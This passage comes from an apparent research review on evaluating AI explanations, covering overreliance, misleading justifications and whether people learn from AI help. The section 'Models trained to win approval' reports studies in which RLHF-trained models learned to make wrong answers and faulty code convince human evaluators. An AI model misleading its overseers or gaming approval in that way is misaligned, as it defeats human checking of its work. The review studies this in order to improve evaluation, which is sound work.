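When an explanation states a rule, an assessor can easily find exceptions by applying the rule literally to cases with known answers and picking out those where it gives the wrong answer. The model may still get many of these cases right, since the rule only summarizes what the model does. Cases that the model gets wrong raise a different problem, because the explanation then supports a false answer.

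Highlighted inputs and prose justifications often state no rule, but readers may still infer one. To find it, the assessor can ask a few people who will not take part in the main test to study the explanation and write down how they would decide new cases. The assessor then looks for cases in which deciding that way would give the wrong answer. The relevant rule is the one readers infer, which may be much broader than the one the designer intended. This step is an inference from the interviews about Alex, in which all nine people drew conclusions that the explanations did not support.

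The examples that people study should also contain exceptions, in about the proportion that readers will meet in practice. If they contain none, the comparison group cannot learn about exceptions and will probably miss them too. The explanation will then seem harmless, because there was no learning about exceptions for it to disrupt. In the vehicle experiment, the people who thought aloud could do well only because the colours gave them another way to get the exceptions right.

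The test needs a higher proportion of exceptions than real life. If one case in ten is an exception, a 20-question test contains only two, so each person's score on exceptions can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The assessor can instead include ten exceptions and ten cases that follow the rule, then use the formula above, with the true value of q, to calculate the effect for the usual mix of cases. Participants should not learn which answers were right until the end, or they will notice that the rule keeps failing and stop trusting it.

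Ignoring exceptions is sometimes right. Williams and colleagues point out that when observations vary a lot, exceptions can lead people away from a pattern that is imperfect but real. If an apparent exception is a recording error or a fluke, a reader who sticks to the rule will do better on future cases than one who tries to explain the exception. Before counting a case as an exception, the assessor should check that its answer is correct and that similar cases turn out the same way.

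## Including cases where the machine is wrong

Readers should reject a machine's wrong answers, however good the explanations sound. A test that includes only correct answers cannot show whether they do, and any explanation that makes people agree more often will score better on it.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

A reader can accept or reject the machine's answer, and that answer can be right or wrong.

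| | Machine's answer is right | Machine's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Reader rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses this scheme and measures overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that people accept. This share is easy to calculate, but it includes cases where people would have made the same mistake alone. Someone who guesses at random will agree with a wrong answer half the time if there are two options and a quarter of the time if there are four. To find out how much the machine contributed, an assessor needs an unaided group or a record of each person's answer before they saw the machine's.

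Some remedies help people when the machine is wrong but hurt them when it is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers made people think harder, for example by delaying the explanation. People accepted fewer of the machine's wrong answers, but also fewer of its right ones.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of an explanation because it combines cases where the machine is right with cases where it is wrong. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. The highlights may have had no effect, or they may have led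 the surgeons to accept more correct predictions and more wrong ones, in amounts that nearly cancelled out.

### Why reasons make a wrong answer easier to accept

A reader shown only a wrong answer can weigh it against what they already think. An explanation adds reasons that they may not have considered and cannot immediately refute. It also makes the machine look competent, since we usually expect someone who can give reasons to know the subject. And reading the explanation feels like checking the answer. It is much easier than working on the problem, and a reader who finds the argument sensible may stop there.

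Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how adding reasons to a wrong answer changes its effect on people's beliefs. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, and the other also saw a short justification written by GPT-3, an early language model.

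A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a justification raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72 (p = 0.0001). Most of the harm therefore came from the label, and the justification increased the label's effect by a little over 40%.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared how far people moved their ratings. Someone who starts by rating a true headline 4 can move only one point towards "true" but three towards "false", so deceptive explanations may have shifted ratings more because there was more room to move in that direction. They also had not planned this comparison in advance.

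People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). But people were less likely to believe the false headline when the justification did not logically support the label (p = 0.02).

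### Doctors and a biased model

By then, researchers had tested whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images showing what the model had used.

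Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and its explanations than without AI. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate the loss.

The experiment shows that explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the harm done by biased predictions, but it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm. Still, a hospital that tested only the standard model would have seen an improvement and might have relied on the explanations as a safeguard. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student* (2024) reports a similar pattern for sorting images. Explanations considerably improved people's performance while they had the AI's help, but also made them more likely to copy its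 answers when it was wrong.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A machine can also give the right answer and a bad reason for it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve under one of four conditions, with 40 people in each, then six more alone. The AI's answers during the middle stage were always correct. When its explanations were incorrect, they pointed to features visible in the picture but misdescribed the style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

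| | No AI | Answer only | Answer and correct explanation | Answer and incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the middle stage | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for descriptions | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

While the AI was helping, people given incorrect explanations did worse than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). They rejected more of the AI's correct answers, so the incorrect explanations caused underreliance.

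The evidence of lasting damage is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues' planned test did not support the claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had seen incorrect explanations did not differ significantly from those who had seen correct ones (p = 0.085), and differed by only about 2 points from those who had seen only answers (p = 0.356). Their accuracy dropped once the AI's help ended, but it dropped almost exactly as much for people who had seen only answers. They still finished 12 points ahead of the group without AI, presumably because twelve correct answers taught them something. Participants' descriptions of the styles provide better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles worse than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046), so they may have learned to recognise the buildings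 while misunderstanding what distinguishes them.

Earlier experiments conflict on whether a bad explanation makes people trust a machine more or less. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) paired accurate advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations and found that the explanations swayed people, which they call a halo effect. In the image-guessing game of *Can You Explain That* (2019), incorrect explanations hurt players' results, apparently because players stopped believing correct answers. In *My, my, how can I resist you*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none.

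The disagreement could be partly due to whether readers notice that an explanation is nonsense. Those who notice have a reason to doubt the answer, but those who don't may take the explanation as a sign of competence. Consistent with this, Baer and colleagues describe a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

People can also notice one fault and miss another. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations that cited real evidence of a scam but weakened a correct warning about it. On average, people rated these explanations 3.00 for helpfulness and 3.14 for supporting their reasoning, but 3.66 for being grounded in evidence. The higher rating was not exactly a mistake, since the evidence was real, but an assessor who asked only whether an explanation cited evidence would have missed that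 it weakened the warning. The study collected ratings, so it does not show how many readers would have fallen for the scam.

### Models trained to win approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a sample of a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The language model can therefore raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

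*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers compared people's judgements of the outputs each model produced before and after RLHF.

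| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted human judgements of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers used the two simple tests in the last row as a proxy for human approval, because they had noticed that people usually judged programs by writing a few such tests.

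Training raised people's approval of the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the outputs more accurate. Laziness does not explain the result, because readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the flawed reward rather than the training method in general.

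Wen and colleagues used small models and strict time limits. They compared two versions of a model, not answers with and without explanations, so their experiment cannot measure how much the arguments themselves contributed. It does mean that test results for an explanation may no longer hold after the developer retrains the model, even if the new version is just as accurate. Repeating the test after such retraining therefore makes sense, though this is an inference and not a recommendation in their paper.

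In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extend the concern to AI agents that do safety research. They argue that when training rewards human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They did not measure this, but it is what one would expect from the results of Wen and colleagues.

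In a newer experiment, *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people correct answers with ordinary explanations and incorrect answers with persuasive ones. They reported trusting both almost equally. Misplaced trust was highest on harder tasks and in fact-based subjects such as medicine and business, and lower in mathematics and law. People who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI were the most susceptible. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one.

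### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that overreliance is inevitable. They suggest that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the risk of accepting the machine's answer. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as solving the problem, people will often do neither. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving.

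In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the correct exit from mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In one condition, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In the first experiment, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones, which take a lot of work to solve without help, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and chose the correct exit more often than people who saw only the suggested exit.

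The second experiment kept the information the same but made it harder to use. Instead of a highlighted line, people saw the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. In the third experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong answer, but this is a very small group, and the color change came close to labeling the AI's mistakes.

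In the fourth experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct exit earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. A rough calculation shows why. If the machine is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check increases a person's expected earnings by at most a fifth of the reward. That is 10 cents for the larger reward and 0.2 cents for the smaller, and hardly anyone would trace a route through a large maze for 0.2 cents. In the fifth experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use and on explanations for harder mazes.

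The experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They are weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, and real explanations of wrong answers may not contain one.

### When a check is worth making

An explanation must therefore make an answer easy to check, and wrong answers must fail the check more often than right ones. The first requirement comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, and the second is an inference from the experiments in which explanations did not help. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also emphasizes whether people can verify an answer, and concludes that explanations rarely enable people and AI together to outperform either alone.

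Suppose a machine is wrong 20% of the time, and 95% of its right answers pass the reader's check. If only 10% of its wrong answers pass, an answer that passes is right with a probability of

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 97%.

If 90% of the wrong answers pass the check, the probability that an answer is right rises only from 80% to 81%, so the reader has learned almost nothing but may feel much more certain.

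The mazes with highlighted routes met both requirements. The programs in the study by Wen and colleagues met only the first. Running a few tests was easy, but after the training, wrong programs could pass every test that the students wrote. The headline justifications often met neither, because they introduced new factual claims that a reader without other sources would have had to look up. However, readers could tell from the text alone when a justification did not support its own label, and those justifications persuaded people less. A similar cause may explain why Fan and colleagues found less misplaced trust in mathematics and law, where readers can follow an argument's logic without knowing many facts.

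The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found no clear average benefit from explanations. The same account could explain this result if explanations help in some tasks and mislead in others. However, an account is easy to fit to results that are already known. A proper test would use a single task and independently vary the effort needed to check an answer and the share of wrong answers that pass the check.

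Before the main test, an assessor can ask a few people who will not take part in it to solve some problems alone and check the machine's explanations of others. The assessor records how long each task takes and how many wrong answers people accept. An explanation is unlikely to reduce overreliance if checking it takes as long as solving the problem, or if it looks equally good for right and wrong answers.

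### Choosing the wrong cases

The clinicians' checklist in *From Algorithm to Bedside* has seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool. One is "What happens when the model is wrong?", which includes who bears the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. The more detailed requirements below are inferences from the experiments, and no published standard contains them.

The wrong cases should be real mistakes by the machine, shown with the explanations it gave for them. Invented mistakes may be much easier to spot, especially if training has made the machine's own mistakes convincing. If the assessor picks only mistakes that are obvious to an expert, the test will make readers look more careful than they are.

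Right answers with faulty explanations need a separate category, because they can make people rely too little on the machine or leave them with a false idea of the subject. Some evaluations already include such cases. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave doctors faulty explanations for recommended insulin doses in ten cases, without telling them, to check whether they trusted the system blindly. A test with ten cases can reveal a serious problem but is too small to measure a moderate one.

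When the machine is wrong, an explanation is harmful if it makes people accept more of the wrong answers than they do when they see the answers alone, regardless of its effect on average accuracy.

Measuring that increase takes many wrong cases. Suppose that people accept half of the wrong answers without an explanation and 60% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, an assessor needs about 385 judgements of wrong answers in each group. If each participant judges 20 answers and only one is wrong, the assessor needs about 385 people per group. If ten are wrong, about 39 people would provide enough judgements, though in practice the assessor needs rather more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

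A test with many wrong answers needs fewer trials but may change how people behave. Fan and colleagues found that trust gradually fell when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, and recovered after a series of good ones. The calculation about the mazes also suggests that the error rate affects behavior, since checking is less useful when errors are rare. If half of the answers are wrong, people may therefore be unusually alert, and the test may underestimate overreliance in ordinary use. One way to check for this is to test one group at the expected error rate and another at a higher rate, then compare what share of the wrong answers each group accepts.

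### Reporting results at the expected error rate

If people do behave similarly at both rates, the assessor can calculate the overall effect for any error rate. When the task is to judge whether an answer is right, adding the explanation changes accuracy by

(1 − w) × R − w × O

- w is the share of the machine's answers that are wrong.
- R is the increase in the share of right answers that people accept.
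- O is the increase in the share of wrong answers that people accept.

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of the machine's right answers from 80% to 85% and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The first increase, R, is 5 points, and the second, O, is 20. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the explanation raises accuracy by 3.75 points. If it is wrong half the time, the explanation lowers accuracy by 7.5 points. The two effects cancel out when the machine's error rate, w, equals R / (R + O), which here is 20%.

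The same calculation applies to the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which explanations raised acceptance by about 14 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones. If these figures are exact, the explanations would improve people's judgements unless the machine was wrong more than about 74% of the time. But the groups were small, so the 5-point figure is very uncertain. If the true increase for wrong answers was 20 points, the threshold would fall to 41%, and a machine's error rate could easily exceed that on hard problems.

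The formula weights both kinds of mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the assessor should multiply O by k. In the invented example, a k of 5 lowers the break-even rate from 20% to just under 5%, so an explanation that looked useful for a machine with a 5% error rate would do slightly more harm than good.

Error rates also change when a system moves to a new hospital or is used by a new kind of user. An assessor who doesn't know the future error rate can report R, O and the break-even rate, and the system's users can compare the break-even rate with the error rate they observe.

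## Testing people later and without the machine

To find out what an explanation has taught people, an assessor has to test them without the machine. When people judge a machine's answers, their score depends on how accurate the machine is as well as on what they know. Similarly, a driver who follows a satnav may reach every address on time and still get lost when the signal drops.

### Why help can raise scores and reduce learning

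People learn a task largely by doing the mental work it requires, such as comparing options, making mistakes and finding out what went wrong. A good answer from a machine makes much of that work unnecessary. It raises people's scores but gives them less practice, so they can perform better with help while learning less.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues with two navigation aids. Both marked people's location on a map, and one also used arrows to show when to turn. People found their way equally well with either aid, but those without the arrows learned more. They had the information they needed but still had to work out the route themselves.

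To test learning, researchers take the machine away, wait, and then give people problems they have not seen before. Some of the problems should require transfer, because people can often answer a near-copy of a practice question from memory. Ai and colleagues already require new cases, with the study material out of sight. The need for a wait is an inference from the weaknesses of the experiments below, none of which is known to have included a long one.

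### Explanations with and without the answer

People who ask for advice often pick up knowledge as a by-product, which psychologists call incidental learning. Gajos and Mamykina tested whether this happens when the adviser is an AI. They showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered three questions that depended on each fact, each about different meals. They had some kind of help with the second question but none with the first or third.

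The AI was simulated and always right, although the researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time. They varied what the AI showed in three experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. For other facts, the same people answered without AI and then learned whether they were right, sometimes with an explanation. The table shows how much of the possible improvement people made since the first question. Someone who rises from 60% to 80% has made half the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

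| What the AI showed | Improvement with the AI | Improvement afterwards, alone | Afterwards, if told only right or wrong | Afterwards, if told right or wrong and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs looked effective when judged only by performance with the AI. But when the AI gave both the answer and the explanation, people learned no more than when they were told only whether they were right. They learned significantly more when the same explanation came as feedback on their own answer (p = 0.018).

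Gajos and Mamykina expected people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice to learn, and were surprised when they didn't. The researchers suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on an answer than to advice they can ignore. People who received only the explanation had to work out which meal it favoured, and learned about as much as people who received feedback with an explanation.

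Comparing results between rows gives weaker evidence than comparing them within a row, because each row comes from a different experiment. Most participants in the first experiment were volunteers, while most in the third were paid. The researchers repeated the third experiment with volunteers and got the same pattern, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the difference between rows. The display might, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the answer otherwise.

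None of these explanations measurably harmed learning. When the AI also gave the answer, the explanation simply taught nothing that the experiments could detect.

### Explaining the mistake a reader is likely to make

People may also fail to learn because an explanation covers what they already know. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by predicting the reader's mistake. They asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for an imaginary person with particular goals, abilities and preferences. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation compared that choice with the one a non-expert would probably make, and mentioned only the differences. For someone who wants to lose weight, for example, the explanation might be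 that running supports this goal better than pilates because running is a cardio exercise.

The researchers predicted people's choices with a model trained on the answers of other non-experts. They analysed results from 628 participants. Each participant chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 with one of the kinds of help, and then for another five without help. The AI was correct about 71% of the time. The final scores below are adjusted for how well participants did at the start.

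| Help in the middle stage | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

People learned more from the contrast with the predicted mistake than from the ordinary explanation (p = 0.02), though the two groups did about equally well while they had the AI. The difference in learning was less than half a question out of five. It is also unclear how much the prediction contributed, because the advantage over a random alternative was only borderline significant (p = 0.09). Perhaps any second option makes people think harder about the first.

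The comparison with people who had no AI needs more caution. According to the paper, the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI. This may have exaggerated how much people learned from the AI. Every group with AI also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show what people would have learned from the answers alone.

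How competent people felt had no correlation with how much they had learned.

### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot can give an answer, an explanation or both, depending on what people ask for. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied how practising high school mathematics with a chatbot affects students. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand students in three grades. Some practised with GPT Base, which offered the language model GPT-4 without special protections. Others used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards to protect learning.

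When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had one. The safeguards largely prevented this loss. The researchers think students used GPT Base as a crutch during practice. The result is good evidence that help can leave people worse at a task than if they had worked without it, but much weaker evidence about explanations. The experiment varied the whole chatbot, so students may have done worse because they copied answers and ignored the explanations.

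In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write all the code correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

People who'd had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01), which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%. They were not significantly faster either. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think they learned by doing this.

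The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
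| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The two people at the top of the table did almost the same as the four who had the assistant write everything, except that they then asked about the code, and they scored more than twice as high. The explanations may have helped them learn, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers, and might have done well anyway. To find out whether the explanations helped, researchers would have to assign people at random to receive them.

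Other experiments have found that AI help improves learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which mathematics scores rose 17% with hints written by ChatGPT and 1.85% with no help. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. But in a second experiment the tool worked no better than showing people a cover letter written by AI, so the benefit may have come from seeing a good example.

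These results are compatible with the losses in mathematics and programming. Someone who is stuck may learn nothing without help, and people can see most of what makes a cover letter good by reading it. But someone can request a program and get one that works perfectly without understanding any of it.

### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

The most impressive case for learning from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that people did not yet have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

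The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. For each concept they kept, they then found chess positions in which it explained the best move.

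In one of these positions, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives the opponent time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without seeing AlphaZero's solutions.

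| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 solutions in 52 puzzles to 24 in 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance. But given those mixed results, the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the evidence is less certain than the published figure suggests.

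The larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may have noticed that the right answer was usually a strange-looking move and started looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They compared lessons on the concepts with lessons on random positions only when teaching the weaker version of AlphaZero. A second group of grandmasters could have studied equally surprising positions unrelated to the tested concepts. If that group had improved just as much, learning the concepts would not explain the improvement.

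Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that elite players' choices can move closer to a machine's on positions they haven't seen. The grandmasters received only moves, so the result doesn't show what a written explanation would have added. They described some of the ideas as "not natural", and the researchers could not say exactly what the examples of one concept had in common.

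### A strategy that outlasted the machine

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, used a proper control group to test learning from a machine. Their 1,155 participants moved through networks in which each step won or lost points. People tend to avoid losses, but the best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points early to reach steps worth 400.

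The researchers created 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations chose a player from the previous generation, watched how that player solved four networks, copied the moves and then tried the networks themselves. Afterwards, they solved new networks alone.

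Of the 600 people in populations without machines, one discovered the best strategy, and four others later learned it. In the populations that started with machines, the strategy always reached the next generation, and in nine out of 15 it survived to the last generation, when the machines had been gone for four generations. Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing, so it is unlikely that they were only copying moves.

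This is strong evidence that people can learn a useful strategy from a machine and use it on new problems without help. But before the experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues removed the roughly 9% of networks in which taking immediate rewards worked better than seeking losses. Participants therefore never saw a network where the strategy was the worse choice, and nobody knows whether they would have noticed one. The typical session lasted only about 14 minutes. The strategy survived because new people kept learning it, so its survival is not evidence of how long any one person remembered it.

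### What Go players' games can show

Professional players of the board game Go have had access to superhuman programs for years but play their matches without them. Their games are therefore a kind of delayed, unaided test, larger than any experiment could be.

*Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of moves fairly stable until early 2017, when a strong program became freely available. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers 31,559 games since 2016, reports that players now use the programs both to learn and to review their games.

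The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, but players could have improved after 2017 for other reasons, such as the new public interest in Go. Shin and colleagues addressed this by studying Korean players who had no access to the programs during military service. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers did. This makes other explanations less likely, but the soldiers may also have had less time to practise, and finding a significant improvement in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differed.

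Even if the programs caused the whole improvement, we can't tell from the games what players learned. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched those of a program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the machine's solutions. Copying works especially well in openings, where the same positions recur. A player who has memorised the program's reply will make the same move as one who understands it, and if a program also judges the quality of the moves, both players will get the top score.

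Researchers could learn more by testing players on positions that have never occurred before, where memorised moves are useless. Improvement there would suggest that players had learned something general, but it would not show whether they learned it from explanations, from the program's answers, or from practising against a stronger opponent. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign players to different kinds of help.

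### Making sure the test is unaided

It is hard to keep participants from using AI. In a pilot for the programming experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did, and some used it for the quiz. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment site and checked recordings of people's screens.

Cheating can hide harm in two ways. If the comparison group secretly uses AI while studying, it may learn as little as the group with the machine. If people use AI during the final test, their scores no longer measure what they learned. Researchers need some way to check for cheating in any remote test, especially one that people take at home a week later.

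### How long to wait

Gajos and Mamykina measured only immediate learning, and Buçinca and colleagues only short-term effects. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did their research, notes that their quiz covered concepts people had used a few minutes earlier. People can answer such questions with information they will have forgotten by the next day.

Testing people only right after they study could mislead an assessor. In an invented example, people who read an explanation get 80% of new problems right at first, and people who studied only the examples get 70%. A week later, the scores are 60% and 66%. The explanation's effect has gone from +10 points to −6, perhaps because the people with only examples had to work out the rule themselves and remembered it better. Nobody has shown that machine-generated explanations produce this reversal, but a test without a delay could not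 detect it.

No published standard sets how long to wait before testing. It seems sensible to match the delay to how long readers will go without the machine before they need the skill. That may be the time until the exam for a student, or several months for a doctor whose system occasionally fails. When that time is unknown, a week is a practical choice. The physics study by Hausmann and VanLehn gives some reason to wait that long, because the benefits of self-explanation were clearer during practice than in an exam a week later.

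An immediate test is still useful because it helps distinguish people who forgot the material from people who never understood it. Different participants should take the immediate and delayed tests, since answering questions is practice. The assessor should also ask what people did before the delayed test. If one group kept using the machine and the other didn't, the delayed scores will also reflect that difference.

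### Which problems to set

The test should include new problems of the kind people practised, and problems that use the same idea in a different form. The nutrition questions were of the first kind, because they tested the same fact with different meals. The programming quiz was closer to the second, because people had written code and then had to find errors in someone else's code, as they would when supervising an AI that writes code.

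Poor results on transfer problems do not by themselves show that an explanation did harm, because the group that studied only the examples may do just as badly. In the circuit study, for example, the groups did not differ significantly on related tasks. The assessor should calculate the explanatory effect separately for familiar and unfamiliar problems, and include exceptions to the rule in both.

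A test question can also contain hints to other questions. In another pilot, Shen and Tamkin saw people scrolling through the quiz to find answers in the code printed elsewhere. They split the questions across pages so that no question contained hints to another on the same page.

### Lost skill and skill never acquired

People can do badly without a machine because they have lost a skill or because they never learned it. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case of loss studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, in which the damage to the skills of an accounting system's users became apparent only when the system was withdrawn after years of use. The programmers, by contrast, did not know Trio to begin with.

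To tell the two apart, researchers need to test people before anyone receives the machine's help and include a comparison group that does the same work without it. The percentages below are invented.

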